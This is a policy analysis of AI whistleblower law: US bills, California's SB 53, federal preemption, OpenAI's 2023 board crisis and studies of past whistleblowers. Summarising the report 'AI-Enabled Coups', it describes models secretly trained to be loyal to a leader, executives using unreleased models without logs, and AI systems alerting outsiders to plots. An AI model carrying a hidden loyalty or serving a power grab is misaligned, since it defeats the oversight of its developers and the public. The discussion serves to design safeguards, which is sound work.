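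One limit of the bill is that it helps only people who have already spoken. It would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but a company could still ask every employee to sign a contract that appears to forbid such reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in a March 2026 report that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses the problem by making the silencing agreement itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI.

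The bill also leaves out people the company doesn't pay, such as academics and volunteers who test models. The developer controls their access and can suspend their accounts when they find something embarrassing. An anti-retaliation rule for them would be harder to write than the article suggests. Developers need to be able to cut off people who misuse a model, and an honest tester who deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour can look the same in the records as someone misusing it, so the burden of proof would matter a great deal.

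The remaining gap concerns equity. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which might cover a company that excludes a former employee from share sales because she reported concerns to Congress. But a court could treat the value of shares in a private company as speculative. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

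Even with that sentence, the bill might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened the equity of former employees who refused to sign a contract, and the bill forbids punishment "because of" a protected report. He would have had no claim unless he could show that the threat was a response to a report he had already made. He also wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public, which the bill does not protect. A rule against silencing agreements would have come closer to covering his case, though the SEC's version protects only communication with the SEC.

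### Why Congress has not passed it

In 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to Sen. Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee responsible for it, Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, the groups included the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Public Knowledge and the National Employment Law Project. According to Capitol Releases, the National Whistleblower Center's chairman is Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

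The groups argued that employees, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about risky technology. The incidents of 2026 support this claim more strongly for weak safeguards than for the attacks themselves. The groups also noted that such warnings often concerned conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal, which is a good reason to prefer this bill to one that protects only reports of illegal conduct.

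Cassidy's committee did not act on the letter. As of June 2026, the latest action on the Senate bill was still its May 2025 referral, and the bill had gained one co-sponsor (Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, 2026). The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee. Fisher Phillips had suggested that budget negotiations and other priorities might sidetrack the bills despite support from both parties.

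Few people have argued against the bill in public. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he could see no real downside, except perhaps that it did not go far enough. An advocate notes in the National Law Review that Congress has repeatedly passed laws with the same basic procedures, unanimously or without controversy, most recently to protect people who report tax violations.

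The best arguments against it concern its breadth and vagueness. A hospital, bank or small business that uses AI might not know what counts as an appropriate response to a danger, and a jury would decide that afterwards. Congress could limit the law to AI developers, but that would exclude people like the nurse, who may see harm that the developer never hears about. Employers could also fear that an employee facing dismissal for poor work would raise a safety concern to protect herself. The requirements of reasonable belief and a specific danger would screen out some of these claims, but employers would still have to defend against them.

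In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors.

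Senate Democrats then voted to block the defence bill in July (Capitol Releases, 2026), although the Senate had passed one for 65 consecutive years. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, disputes over total spending and military action against Iran still made the bill's future uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

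In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, without identifying an objector or a reason. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One was evidently a bill by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana to require an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced AI, and Grassley's may have been the other.

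Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Whoever stopped Grassley may have had other reasons. Paul's objections would also be weaker against a whistleblower bill, which covers just as many industries but requires nobody to build or change a product.

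The larger fight over AI regulation may also have hurt the bill. President Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). It is unclear whether he would apply that view to an employment law. Klobuchar, one of the bill's sponsors, was the top Democrat in talks on a wider AI safety bill, but those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

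On 1 December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to attach to the defence bill. The most prominent proposals concerned exports of AI chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Grassley-Coons amendment will lapse, like all unpassed legislation, when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 unless negotiators include it in the final text and Congress passes the bill.

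Grassley or Coons could then reintroduce the bill in a Congress that Democrats control. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats will take over the committees, so Cassidy will no longer chair the committee that did not act on the bill. Coons and Schatz will be in the majority, though Grassley will not.

### The House's wider AI bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger package, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the draft shares, "to an extent," the strengths of the Senate proposals, which include a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a bar on forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest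 of the proposals but find the same three gaps in all of them.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the draft was then divided among House committees. The rules on frontier AI became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, report incidents, release information about the models and accept checks by independent organisations. Saxena's outline of the Act's duties includes no protection for employees. House leaders sent the companion to Grassley's bill to a different committee, so a whistleblower section might have to pass separately.

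The two bills would work better together. Grassley's bill would protect reports of any violation of federal law related to AI, but federal law contains few safety duties specific to frontier developers. If the FRONTIER Act required companies to write plans for severe risks and follow them, the tester could report that her company had broken its plan, without having to prove a specific danger. Without the whistleblower bill, a federal safety law would depend on what companies report about themselves and what outside verifiers find.

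### Would federal law cancel the state protections?

Grassley's bill has no clause preempting (overriding) state law, so it would add to the protections in California, New York and Illinois. Many supporters of the bills that set safety rules, however, want a single national standard that would override state law.

The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision. It would have kept state rules on how people use AI and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

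According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and openness about risks. It would preserve generally applicable laws, state purchasing, rules for users and protections for minors.

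Protection from retaliation falls outside those three areas, so SB 53's ban on punishing employees would probably survive. Its anonymous reporting channel is at greater risk, because a company could argue that a duty to collect safety reports and give monthly updates is a form of incident reporting. The exception for general laws would not protect the channel, since SB 53 applies only to frontier developers. It would protect California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, because they cover employers in every industry.

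Preemption could still weaken SB 53's protections indirectly. The tester's best argument in California was that her company had ignored its published framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. If Congress cancelled that duty, she would have no breach of SB 53 to report, and her remaining warning would fall below the 50-casualty threshold. If Congress replaced the duty with a similar federal one, she could report a breach of that instead, because section 1102.5 also covers federal law. Employees would therefore lose most if Congress replaced the state duties with weaker ones.

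In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which then leaked. Wiblin, a critic of the proposal, reports that it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. That would remove most of the state laws in California, Illinois and New York, including the California and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported. He mentions no clause on employees, so the effect on whistleblowers would presumably be indirect.

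The draft also matters to whistleblowers because a warning is only useful if the recipient can act on it. Only the US Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt a model, and only from one federal court in Washington. The Secretary would have to prove that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe and that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin says this clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, but he thinks the drafters meant it to be. If he is right, state law could protect the job of an Anthropic employee who warned California's Attorney General of such a risk, but the Attorney General could lack the power to stop the model.

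Wiblin reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption language to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches. Wiblin objected that this still didn't clearly let states halt a model, but accepted that Anthropic had reason to limit federal discretion because some officials in the Trump administration had been extremely hostile to the company.

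The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power. SB 53 could become a target, but general whistleblower laws are less likely targets because they do not regulate AI.

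Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him. This design would be much safer for most employees. But if Congress added whistleblower terms to the same bill, a court might have to decide whether those in California's SB 53 were weaker. SB 53 has a higher danger threshold than Grassley's bill, but only SB 53 requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates. If the court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find SB 53 weaker because of its threshold, and employees would lose the channel. If it compared them rule by rule, employees could keep the channel and gain the lower threshold.

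## Would employees notice a power grab by their own leaders, and could they report it safely?

The engineer who notices a training run missing from the board's log has a harder case than the tester who worries about hospitals, because the person she would report runs her company. Her situation is also hypothetical, since no public evidence shows that the leaders of a frontier developer have used AI to take power illegitimately. The reasons to prepare come from an argument about what more advanced systems would make possible. The best evidence on how insiders would behave comes from November 2023, when senior people at OpenAI accused their chief executive of evading his board's oversight.

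### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country, including an established democracy. They point out that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse, resign or talk. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check.

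By one estimate, the largest AI company could run about 10^23 computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and 10 billion human-level AI workers. Even one million is far more than the number of people any frontier developer employs.

The paper describes three ways an AI workforce could end up serving a few people, one of which is open loyalty to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the robots might be rushed into use before anyone settles what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. In a company, engineers might propose that an AI system replacing senior staff should refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, and managers might reject the idea because it would slow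 the work.

Employees would find it harder to notice a loyalty hidden in the AI models themselves. A chief executive could order AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. The armed forces might eventually buy systems that had passed every test but would still obey him in a crisis.

The remaining route is exclusive access, for example during the months when a company uses a new model only internally. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce about three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A chief executive who kept such a model to himself during those months could use it to plan political strategy, hack into military systems or design weapons.

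This depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper appeared. The two kinds of loyalty also matter much more once armies and governments rely on AI. The paper doesn't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. Its authors suspect that many would consider it only if an easy opportunity arose, so they think even removable safeguards are worth having. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a 2025 deposition that he expected whoever ended up in charge of artificial general intelligence to be skilled at gaining power, with very few exceptions.

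Competition is a good reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios. If several companies have similar models, they can check each other's systems, and an army can buy from more than one. The paper accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but predicts that rising costs, faster progress at the frontier and government centralisation will reduce the number of leading projects.

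### What the argument expects of insiders

The paper treats employees mainly as an obstacle to a plotter. Suppose a chief executive needs 30 engineers to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and each has an independent one-in-20 chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. With only three engineers, that chance rises to about 86 percent, and if AI does all the work, no employee is involved who could report it.

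The paper therefore gives whistleblowing a limited role. In a short passage, it recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a "failsafe measure" for when other forms of openness fail. It puts more weight on independent audits, strict security that binds even senior executives, and sharing information with many people. The figures in the example suggest that whistleblower protections would be most valuable before companies automate most of their research, while a plotter still needs human help.

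Access to the right records matters as much as the number of witnesses. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An employee with access to training data may therefore be able to detect a hidden loyalty that a customer could not.

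In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also assumes that technical staff would be the first to know about emerging risks. She considers a project that the US government runs itself, and lists an internal power grab among the situations that the project should prepare a detailed response to.

### Four cases

The table covers an employee in San Francisco who reasonably believes what she reports. "Ordinary law" means the state and federal rules that apply to many industries.

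| Case | Who inside might see it | SB 53 | Federal bill | Ordinary law | Safer recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loyalty trained into a model | Staff who prepare training data, review code, keep training records or audit models | Protects reports of a broken safety framework; protects a warning only if the harm could be catastrophic | Protects her if the company fails to respond to a specific danger to public safety or national security | Protects reports of fraud on clients or investors | California's Attorney General; the client's inspector general; a member of Congress |
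| Chief executive's private access to an unreleased model | Staff who manage computing power, permissions and logs | Protects reports of a broken framework | May protect her if she reports a security lapse | Usually no protection | An independent director; California's Attorney General |
| Board deceived or bypassed | Senior executives, lawyers, staff who write board papers | Protects reports that the company withheld required information from directors or misled the public about catastrophic risk | Protects her only if the deception breaks federal law or leaves a danger unaddressed | May protect reports of fraud or breached legal duties | Independent directors; the SEC; California's Attorney General |
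| Collusion with a head of government | Staff on government contracts, officials who use the system | Offers little, because the law excludes lawful federal activity and yields to federal contracts | Protects reports of broken federal law and neglected dangers to national security | May protect contractors who report abuse of authority | Members of Congress; a state attorney general |

#### A hidden loyalty

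SB 53 could offer some support to the engineer with the missing training run, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its "developer or user". A model that secretly slants its advice to a client is outside that user's control. She would still have to show that the model could cause harm on the scale the act requires. She might be able to do so if the client used it to direct military drones, but not if the client used it to write policy briefings. Even then, she might not count as a covered employee.

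Fraud law would probably help her more. If the company sold the model to a federal agency while promising impartial advice, it may have defrauded the government. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against such fraud, forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop it. She should report what she has seen, which is the missing run and the data in it, and let investigators establish who the model was meant to serve.

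#### Private access

A chief executive who uses an unreleased model without supervision may not be breaking any rule. Davidson and colleagues suggest that he could justify it as a way to work faster or to avoid creating records that a court might later demand. A systems administrator who sees that his account isn't logged has noticed something important, but she would struggle to describe a specific danger.

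SB 53 would help the employee if the company's published framework promised to log all use of its most capable models, since the exception for the chief executive would then be a violation. Under the federal bill, she might do better to report his unlogged account as a security vulnerability, because whatever his intentions are, anyone who stole his password could use the model unobserved.

#### A deceived board

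The people best placed to notice that a board is receiving false information are usually those who know both what happened and what the directors were told, which may be only a few executives and lawyers. At a listed company, they could report the deception if it also misled shareholders. At a private company, they would have to show investor fraud or a breach of SB 53 or some other legal duty. If a charity controls the company, the office of California's Attorney General, which supervises charities, is a natural place to report.

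Telling the board is the obvious step, but state laws differ in how clearly they protect employees who do so. Illinois's general whistleblower law lists board members among the people employees can report to, while California's probably covers reports to directors but doesn't list them.

#### Collusion with a head of government

In a power grab, the same conduct may be legal or illegal depending on whether the order behind it was lawful. Suppose a president asks a developer for a version of its model that helps an agency search for crimes committed by his political opponents. The engineers who build it might know only that a government customer wants a fraud-detection tool. An official who chooses the targets would know more, and federal whistleblower rules protect her if she reports abuse of authority.

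The engineers would have better protection if they could show that the project broke federal law. SB 53's exceptions for federal activity and federal contracts matter most in this case. An engineer who was unsure whether the order was legal would have a strong reason to wait, and meanwhile the agency could start using the system.

### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Much of the inside story became public in 2026 through testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The dispute closely resembles the case of a deceived board, though it was not about a coup.

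#### What the directors heard

The complaints came from the top of the company. Helen Toner, a director, testified that the process began when Sutskever, a fellow director, contacted her with serious concerns, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman.

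The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had already given Altman written criticism of his management in 2022 (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In recorded testimony, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). She also said that her concerns were entirely about management.

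The directors had seen problems of their own. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She told the court that the board's concerns included Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Tasha McCauley, another director, said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

This is good evidence that insiders can notice when a chief executive misleads a board, and that they may tell the board. However, their own evidence was weaker than its length suggested. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described, because he believed what Murati had told him. The memo covered a disagreement over whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a review by the company's safety board. In 2025, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said the episode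 had taught him that first-hand knowledge is important.

The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether they had done so. He thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's next board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown in trust. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision.

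None of the witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Sutskever and Murati now run competing companies. But Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he also had some reason to avoid criticizing it harshly. OpenAI argues that Musk's lawsuit is mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

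#### Why the staff backed Altman

By 21 November, at least 725 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). They had seen very little of the evidence. The board publicly explained Altman's removal by saying he had not been "consistently candid", but it gave no examples.

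Murati could have told employees more. The board had made her interim chief executive, and according to Toner she refused to continue unless the directors could first make their decision look legitimate. Toner said Murati didn't realize that her own support would do this, and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. Murati's name was first on the staff letter.

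McCauley said she had received reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were meanwhile calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, the two men were using the term that Davidson and colleagues use for the danger they describe. An employee without access to the memo could reasonably have thought the four directors, who acted in secret and gave no reasons, were the ones seizing control.

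Staff also had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After Altman's dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the deal to collapse or to go ahead at a lower price. The deal was back on track once he returned, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

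Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, which made the threat to leave more believable. But many staff didn't want to go because they disliked Microsoft's culture and feared losing money, and some had treated the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarised Business Insider's reporting. Signing therefore didn't necessarily mean that an employee wanted to work at Microsoft or believed Altman had been honest with the board.

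Social pressure probably also contributed. Colleagues put growing pressure on Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and he then signed the letter. He later testified that he signed to stop the company from being destroyed and had not been worried about his equity.

The available evidence isn't enough to separate these motives. Employees who cared only about OpenAI's mission might also have signed, because they thought an unexplained dismissal was wrecking the company. But the crisis shows that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive can still lose if the staff follow him. A director who receives a whistleblower's report needs to be able to show enough evidence to persuade people who have heard only the accused person's account.

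A law like SB 53 would have made little difference to Murati's complaints as she described them, because they were about bad management rather than broken safety rules. But such a law could apply to a skipped safety review. Musk's lawyers allege that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without such a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If a large developer did the same today and its published framework required the review, an employee could report a violation of state law.

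### Why employees may miss a power grab

Secrecy inside the company makes a power grab harder to notice, and some safeguards against one could add to that secrecy. Davidson and colleagues recommend that different teams write a model's rules, turn them into training data and train the model, so that nobody can plant a hidden loyalty alone. This division could also keep any one employee from seeing the whole scheme, but it would still help because a plotter would have to recruit or deceive people in several teams. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that several people review all the code used in development, since a well-hidden loyalty may require unusual code.

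Murati's testimony points to another way that separation can hide a problem. Someone who tells different people different things can avoid detection until those people compare what they were told, as OpenAI's senior executives did. Junior staff rarely have the chance to do this, and a company that restricts contact between teams to prevent leaks makes it even harder.

Staff at a successful company often owe their careers to its founder, and out of loyalty they may give him the benefit of the doubt for longer than an outsider would. But a leader can't easily hide his plans from the colleagues he trusts most. Sutskever and Murati knew as much as they did because they worked closely with Altman. The person most likely to report a power grab may therefore be a disillusioned ally, who would also have to explain why she went along with it until then.

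Shared financial interest can also discourage staff from reporting their leaders. An employee who reported that her chief executive was deceiving investors would reduce the value of her own and her colleagues' shares. In a power grab she might gain a great deal by staying quiet, since the company could become far richer if its leader succeeded. However, a report needs only one person, whereas the staff revolt needed hundreds. In November 2023, about 45 employees had not signed the letter at the time of the published count. Some may have been on holiday, but a group that size could include a whistleblower.

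The earlier calculation is less reassuring if employees influence each other, because it assumed that each of 30 engineers would decide independently. If they all ask the same respected manager what to do and he tells them not to worry, the chance that nobody reports the problem could be close to the chance that he persuades them.

Employees may also be unsure whether anything illegitimate is happening. Chief executives normally control their companies' products, and presidents command armies. In the company example, the engineers would notice that managers had rejected their ethical limits on an AI system, but the dispute would have been an ordinary one about productivity. Davidson and colleagues add that a company could gain control of most of a country's resources legally, by growing faster than the rest of the economy.

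Clear rules would turn some of these ambiguous acts into violations. A company could publish a rule that its models must refuse to plant hidden loyalties and that nobody, including the chief executive, may use an unreleased model unless the use is logged. An employee who discovered an exception would not have to guess what the person responsible intended. The paper warns that people seeking power would find it easy to remove rules that reduce productivity too much, so a rule's wording and its effect on productivity both matter. The company also has to adopt the rule before anyone wants to break it, since a leader who is already plotting has no reason to agree to it.

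Companies can also reduce the number of employees whose job is to think about these risks. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that she belonged to a team that worried about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies would control most AI capability. At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work. The closure left fewer people working on this risk, though it is not evidence of a plot.

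The most serious long-run objection is that automation could leave no employees to witness a power grab. Davidson and colleagues want human teams to keep control of different stages of development even when AI could do everything, and they want several people to review the records of how models behave. They also propose "AI whistleblowing", in which a system asked to help with a coup alerts independent people outside the chain of command.

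An AI system that reports suspected power grabs would be present wherever the work was done, and it would have no shares or career to protect. But the leaders it reported might be able to change its instructions or retrain it, and a system secretly loyal to them would not report them. An AI system could also mistake lawful military work or a novelist's questions for a plot. Its alerts would still need a trustworthy person to receive them.

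### When the recipient is part of the problem

If a report about a power grab reaches the wrong person, the accused may destroy records, dismiss the employee or act sooner than planned. Sutskever dealt with this risk by waiting until he trusted a majority of the board. An ordinary employee knows much less about who is friendly with whom.

A compliance officer who works for the chief executive is a poor choice to receive a report about him. The chief executive could also learn of a report made through SB 53's anonymous channel. Within the company, an independent director is a better choice, if the employee can reach one privately and the director has enough board votes or evidence to act.

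An employee who reports outside the company should choose someone whose job doesn't depend on the people she is accusing. California's voters elect their Attorney General, so neither a chief executive nor a president can fire him. The president can fire the US Attorney General, whom the federal bill names as a recipient of reports. An employee who suspected collusion between her company and the White House would therefore take a serious risk by reporting it to the Justice Department.

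Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, are more independent, but a president can remove them too. Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The SEC could examine whether a company had deceived its investors, but a plot to misuse government power would mostly fall outside its expertise.

The federal bill would protect a report to any member of Congress, so an employee wouldn't have to depend on a single official. The employee could choose from 535 people in two parties, and a president is unlikely to control all of them. Members of the minority can't issue a subpoena on their own, as the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the October dismissals found, but they can make information public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the congressional record, and the Supreme Court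 held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it.

Sending a report to two recipients with different loyalties, such as a state attorney general and a member of Congress from the opposition party, makes it harder for one person to suppress it, but also gives the accused two ways to learn of it. The employee would have to check that the law protects both reports, because SB 53 doesn't clearly cover reports to Congress and the federal bill has not passed.

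Recipients may also be unable to tell whether a report is serious. If an engineer told a state lawyer that a training run was missing from a log, the lawyer might not know whether such gaps were common. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers regularly share information about their models' capabilities, rules and use with auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties. A recipient who knew what a normal log looked like could act on the report sooner.

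All of these protections depend on courts that still work and a government that obeys them. An order to reinstate a dismissed engineer would do little if the person she reported controls the police. The law can therefore help most in the early stages, when a leader is still collecting special permissions and exceptions. But a report is also least likely to sound convincing then, because the leader can plausibly deny that they mean anything.

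### Whistleblowing in a government-run project

Employees would have even fewer people to report to if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against centralisation.

One of her proposals is a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to object to a policy or decision. The State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy have such channels. Some only ensure that leaders hear the objection, and require them to do little about it. Others try to resolve the disagreement, which she thinks suits technical disputes about whether a model is safe.

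Her preferred example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for disputes over matters such as reactor safety:

- A panel of three people reviews the objection. Ideally, they have relevant expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command.
- The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case for her.
- She can appeal if she thinks the panel has not dealt with her concern.

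A surrogate who raised an objection on behalf of a nervous engineer would help her only if several people could have raised it. In a small, secret team, the details might identify her immediately.

It is also unclear whether the law would protect a federal employee for using a dissent channel. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' retaliation complaints, has described the question as "untested". Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which has recommended that Congress explicitly name dissent channels in the Whistleblower Protection Act.

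Many of the project's staff would probably work for contractors, including the existing AI companies. A 2013 defence law extended whistleblower protection to government contractors' employees as a pilot, which Congress made permanent in 2016. The protection uses the same danger standard as the rules for federal employees and also covers reports of abuse of authority relating to a federal contract. Employees of AI developers that already sell to federal agencies might therefore be protected today, although it is uncertain how far the law covers work unconnected with the contract.

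Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the danger test is too strict for AI, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help a contractor who feared losing control of a model, but it might not help one who feared that the project's director was making the model loyal to himself, since that could happen without a catastrophe. Abuse of authority is a more useful ground for the second contractor, and Congress could make it explicitly cover the design of AI systems.

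Employees' protections would depend heavily on where in government the project was located. The contractor law exempts intelligence agencies, and the general rules for federal employees do much the same. Separate rules for intelligence staff and contractors protect some reports to inspectors general and to Congress's intelligence committees, but they leave enforcement to the president, so anyone who reported the president would depend on him for protection.

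Some of the other proposed channels could also deliver a report to the people it accuses. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that has carried critical intelligence to the White House since 1959. In its first year, the system cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. It would work well for a warning that a model was escaping its controls. But if an engineer used it to report a plot by the president's staff, the plotters would quickly learn that she knew.

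Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to stop a training run briefly, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from an expert board with binding powers from Congress. An engineer who found an unexplained instruction in the training code could pause the run without accusing anyone, giving reviewers a few hours to look at the code. A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse this authority to delay the project. She accepts some of that risk and relies on senior approval for longer pauses to limit it.

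Davidson and colleagues recommend more oversight from outside the project, by several government bodies, including congressional committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. They also suggest that the legislature approve the appointment and removal of the project's top officials, and that formal rules forbid using its AI for any person's or party's political gain. A contractor who saw such use could then report a broken rule to a committee that already knew about the project. She would still need a security clearance that her managers could not revoke in retaliation, and a way to show the committee evidence from computers kept off outside networks for security.

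## Do protections and rewards bring more reports, and at what cost?

Lawmakers who protect whistleblowers' jobs or offer rewards assume that doing so will bring more reports. The evidence for this is fairly good for rewards but much weaker for job protection. Nearly all of it concerns fraud, where the law already forbids the conduct and a court can calculate the damage in money.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

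Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to work out how a government office for AI whistleblowers should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

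Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, reading news reports and interviews and filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. He left a field blank if the evidence was thin, so many results are ranges, from the figure if none of the unclear cases had the feature to the figure if all of them did.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
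|---|---|
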